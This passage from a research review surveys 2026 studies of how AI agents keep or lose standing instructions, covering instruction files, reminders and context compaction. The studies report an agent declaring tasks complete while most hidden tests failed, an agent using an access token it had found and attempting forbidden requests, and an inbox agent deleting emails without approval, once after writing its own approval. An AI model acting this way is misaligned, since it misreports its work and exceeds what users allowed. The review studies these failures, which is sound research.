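Zhang and colleagues then tried to correct each model's tendency with stronger instructions on a sample of 260 tasks. They told GPT-4o to be "hyper-vigilant", which raised its rate of warnings from 60% to 88% in plain cases and from 19% to 65% in overloaded ones. But its rate of correct silence fell from 88.3% to 53.3%. They told GPT-5.2 to speak up only when absolutely necessary, which raised its rate of correct silence from 41.7% to 55% but lowered its rate of warnings in overloaded cases from 92% to 57%.

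These results suggest that prompting mainly trades one kind of error for the other. More reasoning, however, can help a model miss fewer occasions without raising more false alarms. Between no reasoning and high effort, GPT-5.2's warnings in overloaded cases rose by 27 percentage points, while its rate of correct silence barely changed.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the instruction. An extra test run wastes some time, and an unnecessary mention of a cello is a minor annoyance. If an assistant asks for approval before every harmless action, the user may start approving requests without reading them.

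### Rules that fail within a single message

A model can break a rule it has just read, even in a short conversation. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (March 2026), Mittal gave models a writing task with a formatting rule and added another task to the same message. The rules included writing only in capital letters, avoiding commas and ending with an exact phrase. The added tasks ranged from answering a trivia question to solving five arithmetic problems or summarising a news article.

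Mittal used 90 writing prompts, six for each of 15 types of rule, and had a program check every response. The models were OpenAI's o4-mini (April 2025), DeepSeek-V3.1 (August 2025) and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B (December 2024). Across all the experiments, they answered more than 8,000 prompts.

Without an added task, the models followed the rule in 86% to 89% of cases. Mittal summarises that adding tasks lowered compliance by 2 to 21%, although the detailed results show drops of 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points. Ten of the 18 comparisons were statistically significant at the usual threshold, without correction for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek followed the rule more often with three arithmetic problems than with one, so more work didn't always lower compliance.

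The prompts averaged between about 100 and 900 tokens, so dilution over a long conversation can't explain these failures. Mittal suggests that while the model is writing, its internal representation of the task crowds out the rule, but the experiments measured only the responses.

Rules about the end of a response were among the most easily broken. When Mittal added one arithmetic problem, compliance with rules requiring an exact closing phrase fell by 50 points for DeepSeek and 17 for each of the other models. Compliance with a ban on commas fell by 11 points for DeepSeek and didn't change for the others. Compliance with bans on particular words didn't fall for any model. With only six prompts per rule type, the exact sizes of these differences are unreliable.

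Mittal compares this to human prospective memory. A ban applies to every word the model writes, whereas a closing phrase requires an action at one later moment. Another, simpler explanation is that a model may obey a word ban only because it wouldn't have used those words anyway, but it can't produce an exact closing phrase by accident.

Some of the apparent forgetting may come from how the model interpreted which part of the response a rule covered. One prompt asked for a rap about Alexander the Great that ended with "Peace!" and nothing after it, and also asked for a summary of an article. o4-mini ended the rap correctly and wrote the summary underneath. Another prompt asked for exactly three names for a dog as bullet points, plus the answer to an arithmetic problem. o4-mini gave three names, but the checker counted its arithmetic steps as extra bullet points.

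Mittal examined 187 failures in which the model had completed the added task correctly and had followed the rule when that task was absent. In many of them, the model followed the rule in the first part of its response but not in the second. A user might well count this as a failure, but the model may have taken the rule to cover only the task it came with, rather than forgotten it.

"Run the tests after every edit" requires a specific action at a specific moment, as the closing-phrase rules do. "Delete nothing until I approve" is phrased as a ban, but unlike a ban on commas, it matters only when the agent is about to delete something, which may happen once in several hours. Mittal's results therefore give little reason to expect it to be as robust as the comma ban.

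### Does a reminder restore compliance?

Mittal reports that compliance returned to between 90% and 100% with a final sentence reminding the model to follow all the formatting instructions above. Compliance was often higher than it had been without any added task.

The comparison changed much more than that sentence. The version with the reminder also moved the rule to the top, restated it in standard wording and labelled it "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION". It dropped the original writing task too, so a model that had been asked to write a rap and summarise an article, for example, now only had to summarise the article and follow the rule.

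Response lengths reflect the lighter workload. With a trivia question, responses averaged 558 tokens in the original version and 248 in the version with the reminder. With one task removed, the model also can't apply the rule to one task and not the other. Mittal acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the rewording, the label and the final sentence.

A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the reminder's effect. Mittal gave the models one, two, three or five rules at once, with zero, one or three arithmetic problems, and either included or omitted a final reminder. A response counted as compliant only if it followed every rule.

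| Model | Without reminder | With reminder | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 82.8% | +5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 77.5% | 79.2% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.7% | 94.2% | +2.5 |

In the first experiment, the average gains were between 12.7 and 17.7 points. The gains here are smaller and could be due to chance, since they come from a single run with about 120 responses per model for each setting. Results for individual combinations ranged from a gain of 30 points to a loss of 30, but each combination had only ten prompts with the reminder and ten without.

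The number of rules made a larger difference. Without any arithmetic, o4-mini always followed the rule when given only one, but when given five, it followed all of them in only 55% of cases. Compliance with each rule may have fallen much less than that, because a model that follows each of five rules 89% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all five about 56% of the time.

These results are weak evidence that a general reminder placed shortly after the rules helps. The experiments didn't test reminders that restate a specific rule when it applies, many thousands of tokens later, as reminders in working agents are often meant to do.

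### Results on newer models

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, both from early 2026, and six open models. The agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step it must choose an everyday activity and carry out any tasks that have come due. The tasks are explicit, such as taking medication at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens. The menu of actions contains decoys, and some cues appear only if the agent checks a clock, an inbox or another source.

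The main score, F1, penalises both misses and false alarms. An agent that completed 64 of the 81 tasks on time and took 17 actions that weren't due would score 79%. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78.9% without any help, and GPT-5.4 scored 72.5%. GPT-5.4 rose to 79.1% when it could choose to receive periodic nudges to check for changes. (The paper's abstract gives 65.1% as GPT-5.4's best result, but the detailed results show this as the average of all eight models.)

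Automatic nudges every 30 simulated minutes were less successful. Across the eight models, they increased the number of wrong actions from 199 to 489 and lowered the average score from 60.0% to 57.8%. Even the best setup completed, on average, only half of the tasks set on one day for a later one. PM-Bench doesn't pair its tasks with recall questions, so a miss could mean that the agent had lost the instruction.

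*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same simulated week with two Anthropic models from autumn 2025, with extended reasoning switched off. Without an added memory system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 57% of the tasks and took 18 wrong actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 46% but took 46 wrong actions. Adding similarity search reduced Haiku's misses to 37% but increased its wrong actions to 60.

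One task shows that retrieving an instruction can cause a false alarm. The agent has to call an insurance desk at a set time. When a related subject came up before then, two memory systems retrieved the plan, and the agent proposed making the call too soon. After the user cancelled the call, one of the two systems led the agent to propose it again.

Bei and colleagues built a system that keeps a list of pending tasks and decides separately whether each one is due. It removes one-off tasks once the agent has acted on them, and any task the user cancels. With this system, Sonnet missed 25% of tasks and took 8 wrong actions, while Haiku missed 32% and took 6. Missed tasks and wrong actions both fell, but the system had an advantage in this test because the scorer gave it feedback after each simulated day, which it could use on later days.

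## Controlled tests of instruction files in coding agents

Compliance is easier to measure in coding agents than in dialogue, because the code can show whether the agent followed a rule each time it applied. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) put one rule in Claude Code's CLAUDE.md file and counted how often the agent followed it across 1,650 sessions.

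### One rule and 16,050 functions

The rule required the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked", and gave an internal audit system as the reason. The rule was too simple to misunderstand. After each session, a program checked the first line of every new or changed function, 16,050 in all.

Without an instruction file, the agent added the comment to none of 1,669 functions. With the rule on line 2 of a 250-line file, it added the comment to 67.7% of functions. The file had a very large effect, but the agent still omitted the comment about a third of the time.

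McMillan varied the files around the rule but kept the rule's wording the same. McMillan ran 50 sessions with each version of the files, ten on each of five coding tasks. Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a small template for web applications.

| Feature of the files | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
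| Line with the rule, in a 250-line file | 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; plus AGENTS.md; plus two more in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in AGENTS.md | Absent; present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. That could mean the feature has no effect or the experiment was too small to detect one. To tell these apart, McMillan calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by about 10 to 1 for file length and 19 to 1 for the contradicting rule. These ratios depend on how large an effect one expects beforehand. Both fell to about 5 to 1 under the least favourable assumption McMillan tried.

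The results for position and number of files have no such support. McMillan's claim that the experiment at least rules out differences of more than about six percentage points seems too strong. Compliance was 6.0 points lower with the two subfolder files, with a margin of error of about 5.9 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from close to zero to about 12 points.

### The advice to keep files short

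Anthropic's limit is 200 lines per file, while a HumanLayer guide that McMillan cites allows about 300. Of the four files, the 25-line one had the lowest rate of compliance with the rule, although it should have had the highest if extra length made the agent overlook the rule.

File length may still matter. A 250-line file contains roughly 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, much less than the contexts in which dilution should have a large effect. Some projects have 5,000-line files, and McMillan didn't test any that long.

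The contradicting rule was also fairly mild, since it barred ordinary comments inside functions but didn't mention "@tracked". A rule against that exact comment might have had more effect.

### Differences between tasks and within a session

Compliance varied much more between tasks than between versions of the files.

| Task | Functions per session | Functions with the comment | Change in odds per further function |
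|---|---|---|---|
| Add a health-check address | 1.0 | 82.6% | Too few functions |
| Build a button | 1.2 | 84.4% | Too few functions |
| Add a login system | 16.0 | 72.7% | No significant change |
| Reorganise a sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% | −4.5% |
| Build an analytics page | 15.0 | 71.3% | −16.9% |

The sidebar task was the only one that mainly involved changing existing code. The existing functions didn't have the comment, so they may have acted as examples against the rule. But the tasks differed in many other ways, and McMillan warns against drawing a general conclusion from one comparison.

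McMillan also found that compliance tended to fall as a session went on. On average, each further function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6%. Odds are the chance of compliance divided by the chance of an omission, so a compliance rate of 70% means odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. If the odds fell by 5.6% at every step, after ten steps they would be

2.33 × 0.944^10 ≈ 1.31,

which is a compliance rate of about 57%. After 20 steps, the rate would be about 42%.

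This constant rate is misleading because it averages three tasks with very different patterns. At the analytics task's rate of decline, compliance of 70% would fall to 27% after ten steps. Compliance on the login task did not decline overall. In one common type of file, it was 90% over the first three functions, 55% over the next twelve and 84% after that. McMillan had not planned this analysis and noticed the pattern while inspecting the data, so the analysis needs to be repeated in a new experiment.

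Compliance also depended on the type of file. In the analytics task, it fell from 98% to 66% to 14% over the same three stages in files that defined components (reusable parts of a page), but stayed high in files that defined whole pages or their layout. If the only cause were the growing amount of text after the rule, compliance should have fallen in those files too.

Many omissions also came early. The agent left out the comment at least once in 756 of the 1,150 main sessions that had an instruction file, and in those 756 sessions the median first omission was at the fourth function. It then added the comment to 55% of later functions, so one omission didn't make it abandon the rule. An omission might still make further ones somewhat more likely, but we can't tell from the 55% figure, because sessions with an omission probably had lower compliance from the start.

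In 112 sessions, the agent explicitly acknowledged the rule in its output, yet 28% of the functions in those sessions lacked the comment. The rule had reached the model, so a missing instruction can't explain these failures.

The exact rates don't generalize well to other codebases or models. On a larger application, Sonnet 4.6 complied in 56.7% of functions, 11 percentage points less than on the template with the same instruction file. Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, complied in only 54.9% of functions on the template. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it ran in a newer version of Claude Code that turned on extra reasoning by default. Opus 4.7 also replied with a question instead of code in about a quarter of its sessions.

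Each session contained only one user request and no later user messages, so the experiment provides little evidence about long conversations. The rule was also unusual because the agent could follow it within the text it was already writing. A rule such as "Run the tests after every edit" requires a separate tool call, and McMillan leaves open whether compliance with such rules would follow the same pattern.

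### The "instruction budget"

Another argument for short files is that a model has an "instruction budget" and can't follow more than about 150 to 200 instructions at once. In May 2026, Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI systems, traced this figure to a benchmark in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025). In that benchmark, 20 models had to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words, each counted as one instruction. The best models included 68% of the words when given all 500.

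The figure is already out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports similar results for three of the original models, but newer models included all 500 words, so Arize had to lengthen the list to find their limits.

| Model | Result with longer lists |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Began to miss words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000 |
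| Claude Opus 4.7 | Included about half at 5,000, when it didn't refuse the request |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Did well up to 5,000, then often used up its output on reasoning |
| GPT-5.5 | Included 99% up to 5,000, apart from a dip at 4,000 |

Arize puts the new limit at about 2,000 instructions, but acknowledges that including a word is only a proxy for following other kinds of rule. A model can work through a list of words as it writes, but to follow a rule like "run the tests after every edit", it has to recognize when the rule applies.

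Models do much worse when the rules are more varied and the scoring is stricter. In the preprint *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules at once. The rules covered length, required and forbidden words, exact openings and endings, and the number of paragraphs. With 80 rules, none of the models produced a response that followed all of them.

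Different scoring explains part of the gap between these results. Arize measured the share of words included, whereas Eliav counted only perfect responses. Small failure rates compound, as with Mittal's sets of five rules. If a model follows each of 80 independent rules 95% of the time, it gives a perfect response less than 2% of the time. At 99% compliance per rule, it gives one about 45% of the time.

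Some rules are also hard to follow on their own. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4o included required keywords 98% of the time but met a rule about the number of sentences only 73% of the time. Of six style rules for Python code, it always followed three, but it kept to the line-length limit 86.8% of the time and followed the rule on variable names 79.4% of the time. Its average across the six was 94%. Even if adding rules made no individual rule harder, GPT-4o would follow all six only about 68% of the time if the failures were independent.

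McMillan's result on file length is consistent with the idea of a budget, because McMillan changed the text around a single rule and scored only that rule. A team with 80 rules in its file cares about all of them, and the agent can break any one. Rules can also interfere with one another, as when a word limit leaves too little room for all the required words. Cutting rules should therefore reduce the total number of violations, while cutting background text may have little effect.

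But a budget derived from writing tests can't be applied directly to an instruction file, because every rule in those tests applies to the same response, while most rules in a coding session don't apply at any given moment. After a particular edit, only three of a file's 200 rules might apply, and the difficulty may be recognising which three.

Eliav also compared placing the rules in the system prompt with placing them in the user's message. With 160 rules, the system prompt placement worked better for some models and worse for others. These results are not evidence that moving CLAUDE.md from the user message to the system prompt would help in general.

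### Costs and benefits of instruction files

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether instruction files help agents complete real programming tasks. It used 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from 12 less well-known projects whose developers had already written instruction files. The agents were Claude Code, Qwen Code and two versions of Codex, each with a different model. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed the task's tests.

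Each agent tried every task without a file and with one generated by a language model. On the 138 tasks, it also tried them with the developers' own file. Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. However, each agent tried each task only once per condition.

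The generated files raised the cost of running the models by 20% on the popular projects and 23% on the others. Agents took more steps, ran more tests and read more files. On the popular projects, GPT-5.2 used 22% more reasoning tokens with a generated file. Most of the files described the project's layout, but these descriptions didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

In an earlier version of the abstract, Gloaguen and colleagues wrote that instruction files "generally reduce" success. The current version reports no significant change in success but still advises against generated files. It recommends limiting instruction files to requirements that an agent can't find in the project, such as unusual conventions.

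The researchers also conclude that agents follow these instructions well. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't. This doesn't contradict McMillan's finding that agents often omitted a simple comment, because the two studies measured different things. Gloaguen and colleagues measured how much a mention increased a tool's use, and didn't count how often agents failed to use uv when they should have. By their measure, McMillan's rule also succeeded, since it raised use of the comment from zero to about two thirds of functions.

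The files may have been useful even if the success rate didn't change. Tests usually check whether code works, so an agent wouldn't score higher for using the team's preferred package manager.

Other evaluations have had different results. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) cites one in which rules files improved task success, one in which they reduced running time and output, and one that found no measurable effect on correctness.

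### A rule that clashed with the task

Dhuri tested four coding agents with a 278-word rules file, with a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rules, and with no file. Dhuri preregistered the hypotheses and analysis code in an online archive. The agents worked on small web applications in three steps, and hidden tests scored the result.

| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
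|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with Opus 5.5 | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI, with GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI, mainly with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode, with a DeepSeek model | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, lost almost a third of its score because it applied one rule very broadly. The rule required senders to attach an idempotency key to requests they might repeat, such as a payment after a lost connection. The key is a label that lets the server recognise a repeat and avoid charging the customer twice. The instruction file gave payment calls and webhooks (automatic messages between services) as examples.

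Codex CLI added this requirement to other parts of the applications, although the tasks didn't call for it. The hidden tests sent no keys, so many of them failed. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete when its code passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. The tests it had written itself did pass.

This was a false alarm in TriggerBench's terms only if one accepts Dhuri's reading of the rule. The file also required agents to do exactly what each task asked and, when a requirement was ambiguous, to choose the strictest reading consistent with the task. Dhuri hadn't planned this conflict and considers Codex CLI's reading defensible. Under that reading, the other three agents failed to follow the rule. A compliance rate therefore means little unless people agree on when the rule applies.

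The size of the loss is uncertain. It came from 6 of 12 applications, each of which Codex CLI built only once with the rules file. The applications were tiny, so a single decision could make half of the tests fail, and mistakes in earlier steps carried over into later ones. But Dhuri cites a similar result by Xu and Wu, who gave agents instruction files that no longer matched the project's code. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the outdated file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

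The experiment had little chance of showing a benefit from the rules file, because even agents without the file avoided the common programming errors that many of its rules prohibited, such as storing money amounts in a format that causes rounding mistakes. Automatic checks flagged 31 possible errors in the finished code, but Dhuri read each one and found only false alarms.

Dhuri also tested whether the rules lost influence between the first step and the third. The number of flagged lines per 100 lines of new code rose by 2.18 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 4.96), so the result was inconclusive. Dhuri planned to rerun any agent whose flags rose by more than a set amount, this time restating the rules at every step. Claude Code and Codex CLI both exceeded that threshold, but Dhuri didn't do the reruns, so the study provides no evidence on whether such reminders help.

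### Forbidden actions behind a gate

In another part of the study, Dhuri gave three of the agents tasks that might lead them to do something forbidden. Gemini CLI was left out because its prepaid credit had run out. The tasks involved a prohibited way around a refused request, a destructive administrative command, a planted instruction to send away an access token, and a recommendation to install a made-up software package. Dhuri switched off the agents' usual permission prompts to test the instruction file without them.

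For the first three temptations, a gate between the agent and an imitation online service checked each request against a fixed list and blocked any that the list prohibited. Agents attempted a forbidden request in five of the 90 runs with the gate, three without a file and two with the rules file. All five were OpenCode runs, including one with seven attempts, and the gate blocked every attempt.

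Dhuri intended to run the no-file and rules-file conditions with and without the gate, but because of a script error they ran only with it. The neutral-file condition ran only without it, as planned. The study therefore can't show how often the rules file alone would have prevented a forbidden request. The number of attempts can be compared between the two gated conditions, but the difference, three against two, is far too small to be informative. Each condition had only 15 runs per temptation, fewer than the 20 that Dhuri set as the minimum for a verdict.

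With the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. The service rejected them in 3 of those 7.

The rules file may have prevented the agent from using credentials it hadn't been given for the task, which the gate allowed. In the runs with the destructive command, the file included an extra rule against this. Without a rules file, OpenCode found an access token in the project and used it in all five runs. The gate let those requests through because its list prohibited the destructive command but not the use of the token. With the rules file, OpenCode tried to use a token it had found in only one of five runs, and the gate blocked that attempt because it was aimed at the destructive command.

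## Tests of what happens to instructions when a conversation is summarised

In the experiments on instruction files, agents broke rules that were still in their context. Compaction can remove a rule from the context while the user who gave it still believes it applies. The model then can't connect an edit or a deletion with the rule, and asking it to repeat the rule doesn't help either.

### From 100,000 tokens to a few hundred

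Compaction commonly starts when a conversation fills 90% to 95% of the model's context window. The harness has a language model, usually the one doing the work, summarise the conversation, then starts a fresh context with the summary in place of the old messages.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which conversations of about 100,000 tokens were reduced to summaries of roughly 350 to 860 tokens. Conversations of 10,000 tokens produced summaries of nearly the same length, so the summary of a longer conversation has to cover far more material in the same space, leaving less room for any one instruction.

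One of the summarisation prompts tested, from Anthropic's documentation, asks for anything that would help the model continue the task, such as its current state and next steps. An instruction like "Delete nothing until I approve" doesn't obviously qualify, because an agent can continue clearing out an inbox without it.

### An inbox agent told to wait

A public report of an agent that had deleted a user's emails led Wang and colleagues to build an experiment around such an inbox. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model from 2025, 460 emails and tools for listing, reading and deleting them. The user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to". The deletion tool itself did not require approval. Whenever the agent stopped, a script prompted it to continue but never approved a deletion.

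The emails came to about 157,000 tokens and the harness compacted the conversation at 100,000, so the agent couldn't finish without a compaction. The researchers ran the task up to the compaction 20 times and resumed each run five times, each time with a different phrase, such as "Continue", for a total of 100 sessions. They then resumed the same runs with the user's instruction added to the first new message.

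No agent deleted anything before compaction. After compaction, agents deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. When the instruction was restated, they did so in 13 of 100.

The summary that the agent resumed from still contained the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. By the reported counts, agents deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had lost the instruction (37%). In one session that the researchers describe, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails.

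The 13 sessions with a restated instruction are harder to explain, because the rule was in the newest user message when the agent resumed. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it called the deletion tool while asking for confirmation, and eventually deleted eight emails.

Missing text therefore can't be the whole cause. When a summary describes a deletion job and the user then says "Continue", an agent may take that as permission even when the rule is also present. Or compaction may have had little to do with these 13 failures. Agents followed the rule in every run before compaction, but there were only 20 separate runs. If agents broke the rule in 13% of runs with or without compaction, 20 clean runs in a row would still occur about 6% of the time. Either way, the remedy for these sessions is a gate on the deletion tool, since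 the agents already had the rule.

### How often a summary keeps an instruction

For a wider test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 standing instructions, such as "When you give measurements, use metric, not imperial". They placed one at the start of each long conversation, introduced by "For the rest of this session". A language model then judged whether the summary still contained the instruction, and its judgements matched a human's in all 50 cases checked.

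On average, 17% of the instructions survived, but the results varied widely. The average includes two methods that don't write summaries and kept almost nothing, one of which only retains the last five turns. It also includes GPT-5.4-mini, which kept anywhere from 7% to 98%.

| Method | Tool-using agent | Long research task | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
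| gpt-oss-120b, prompt with a section for constraints | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompt with a section for constraints | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |
| Separate list of instructions | 93.7% | 95.1% | 90.3% |

(GPT-5.4-mini summarised conversations of 220,000 tokens, and the others 100,000.)

The chat conversations were the hardest but also the least natural. The researchers made each one by joining about 128 shorter conversations on similar topics, so a summariser might reasonably have treated an early instruction as part of a conversation that had already ended.

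Users can make an instruction slightly more likely to survive. On the tool-using conversations, introducing the instruction with "This is an important constraint:" and leaving out the phrase about the session raised survival from 9.1% to 22.0% for gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt. Using both phrases raised it only to 24.1%. Position mattered more. With the other prompt, the same model kept 36% of instructions from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the latest one. Wang and colleagues think later instructions survive more often because they are closer to the request for a summary, which comes at the end of the conversation. Repeating an instruction also helped, but repetitions beyond about 30 added little.

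The researchers also tested behaviour by ending each conversation with a request and two possible responses, only one of which followed the instruction. In the tool-using conversations, gpt-oss-120b chose the one that followed the instruction 46% of the time when nobody had given the instruction, and only 65% of the time when the instruction was at the start of the unsummarised conversation. When the instruction came after a summary, the rate was at least 95%.

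A smaller test let the model write its own replies and tool calls. It followed the instruction in 73% of full conversations, 32% of compacted ones and 99.7% of compacted ones with the instruction restated at the end. (These rates leave out responses that the judge couldn't classify.)

A short summary followed by the rule worked better than the complete conversation, as expected if a long conversation dilutes instructions. Compaction can make an assistant more likely to follow an instruction, provided that something puts the instruction's text back.

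### Keeping a separate list

The method in the last row of the table stores standing instructions separately from the summary. A small language model checks each user message as it arrives for instructions meant to last. The harness adds these to a list and attaches the list after every summary. In the three sets of conversations, this raised compliance on the two-choice test from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

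Explicitly asking the summariser to state each lasting instruction helped much less. The share that survived in the chat conversations rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for a Qwen3 model. The list probably works better because the small model processes each message separately, while the instruction is new, and doesn't have to find it later among hundreds of messages.

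The list covers only what users type, so it would miss a rule in a file that the agent opens. The small model also checks the existing list only to avoid duplicates. So if the user later says "go ahead and delete them", the earlier rule against acting would presumably stay on the list, and the agent would have to work out which instruction still applied.

### Rules that disappear during long coding tasks

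Planted instructions have little to do with the conversation around them, which may make them easy to discard. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied rules that were part of the task. In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The rules, given in the first message, are not to copy the original, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation.

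The summarisation prompt included a request for constraints that should persist. Even so, the first summary in a run omitted about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted about two. Each summary is based on the previous one, so there is no obvious way for an omitted rule to reappear.

The increase may be somewhat exaggerated, because the figures for late summaries come disproportionately from the models that left out the most rules. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary and GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, while Claude Opus 4.6 left out only 0.51. The two GPT models also compacted much more often than Claude at the lower thresholds.

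Benchmark scores showed little of this. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted the conversation at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000, although the lower threshold led to many more summaries. The score measures whether the rebuilt program works, and an agent can produce a working program without knowing that it was not allowed to use the internet.

After each compaction, Salle and colleagues checked whether the agent broke each rule before the next one. They excluded runs in which the agent had broken a rule before its first compaction. Agents broke rules omitted from the summary in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and rules retained in it in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). The difference could easily be due to chance, and all 26 violations were of the internet rule. Compaction also can't explain most of Opus 4.6's violations, since in 10 of its 12 runs with violations, the model broke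 a rule before any summary existed.

### 269 instructions from real users

Salle and colleagues then examined 44 sessions between people and Claude Code in which the harness had compacted the conversation at least once. A language model extracted 269 user constraints that still applied at that point. Another call to the model checked whether the next summary conveyed each one, and found that 81% were kept. The figure was 75.5% when a different company's model did the checking.

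| Kind of constraint | Example | Lost from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | Show a warning under a given condition | 6.2% |
| How to work | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | Don't touch a given part of the project | 36.8% |

Summaries lost rules about how to work almost six times as often as they lost descriptions of what to build. In the planted-instruction tests, Wang and colleagues also found that summaries kept instructions about process least often.

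Salle and colleagues argue that an agent can recover the first kind of instruction from the work itself. If the user asked for a warning and the agent has half built it, the code is on disk, perhaps with a test, and the agent will see it when it reopens the file. A request to pause between phases leaves no such trace, and neither does a request to stay out of the payments folder, because a folder the agent has avoided on purpose looks the same as one it hasn't reached yet.

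This explains why losing a description of the product does less harm. It doesn't quite explain why summaries lose fewer of these descriptions, since the judge looked only at the summary and not at the files. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, and it uses the product description to decide what to do next. The agent also can't recover everything from the code, since neither a feature it hasn't started nor a rule about pausing is visible there.

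Salle and colleagues' 81% seems hard to reconcile with the 17% Wang and colleagues found for planted instructions. Planting alone doesn't explain the gap, because Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints from real software issues, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. But the two studies used different summarising models and different standards, and neither figure is a general survival rate. Wang and colleagues required the summary to state the constraint as an instruction, while Salle and colleagues also accepted a summary that clearly implied it.

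Losing an instruction also does less damage if the agent would have done the same thing anyway. On the constraints from software issues, gpt-oss-120b chose the compliant response at least 80% of the time after compaction, even when the compaction method had kept fewer than 1% of them. Some of the real users' constraints came up again later in the session. Of these, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had lost (29%) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19%), a difference that could again be due to chance. Half of the lost constraints that the researchers followed up never came up again.

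### Repeated summaries and labels

Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, measured how much is lost when instructions are compressed repeatedly. They took 20 sets of agent instructions from public code projects and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compress them to half their length, using Claude Code's compaction command. After one round, 53% of the safety rules remained, about what deleting half the lines at random would leave. After five rounds, 10% remained.

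The prompt had asked the model to keep every safety rule word for word. Some of the loss may come from the test itself, because the researchers cut off any output that exceeded the length limit before scoring it, which could have removed rules near the end. The result matters mainly for rules that exist only in the conversation, since Claude Code reloads a project's main CLAUDE.md file after each compaction.

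To fix this, Zerhoudi and colleagues label each line before compressing anything. A classifier sorts lines into constraints, procedures, beliefs, preferences and past events. Ordinary software then keeps the constraints and procedures unchanged and shortens or drops the rest. If the protected lines don't fit in the space allowed, the software reports the result as unsafe.

The software kept 100% of the constraints when it had space for 50% of the original text, 95% with space for 25%, and 80% with space for 10%. Over five rounds it kept 96%. High figures are close to guaranteed, because the software never rewrites a line labelled as a constraint and the test counted only constraints that the classifier had recognised. "Run the tests before merging" would count as a procedure. In the same comparison, 92% of procedures survived with space for 50% of the text, but only 47% with space for 10%.

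The researchers also tried compressing first and putting the rules back afterwards, which kept 83%, 65% and 60% of constraints at the three sizes. They conclude that labelling has to come first. However, the version that restored rules afterwards also found them differently, by searching for words such as "never" and "must not", a cruder method than the classifier. Better detection could account for some of the advantage of labelling first.

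Both approaches are weakest at detecting rules. Many rules are phrased as facts, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin", which implies that the agent must not recommend certain drugs. Searching for rule-like words found none of the test rules in this form. GPT-5.4-mini found 62% when asked to classify each line, and 90% when asked instead whether removing the line could make some action unsafe. The software does not protect facts that the classifier mistakes for background.

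### When restoring the rule restores the behaviour

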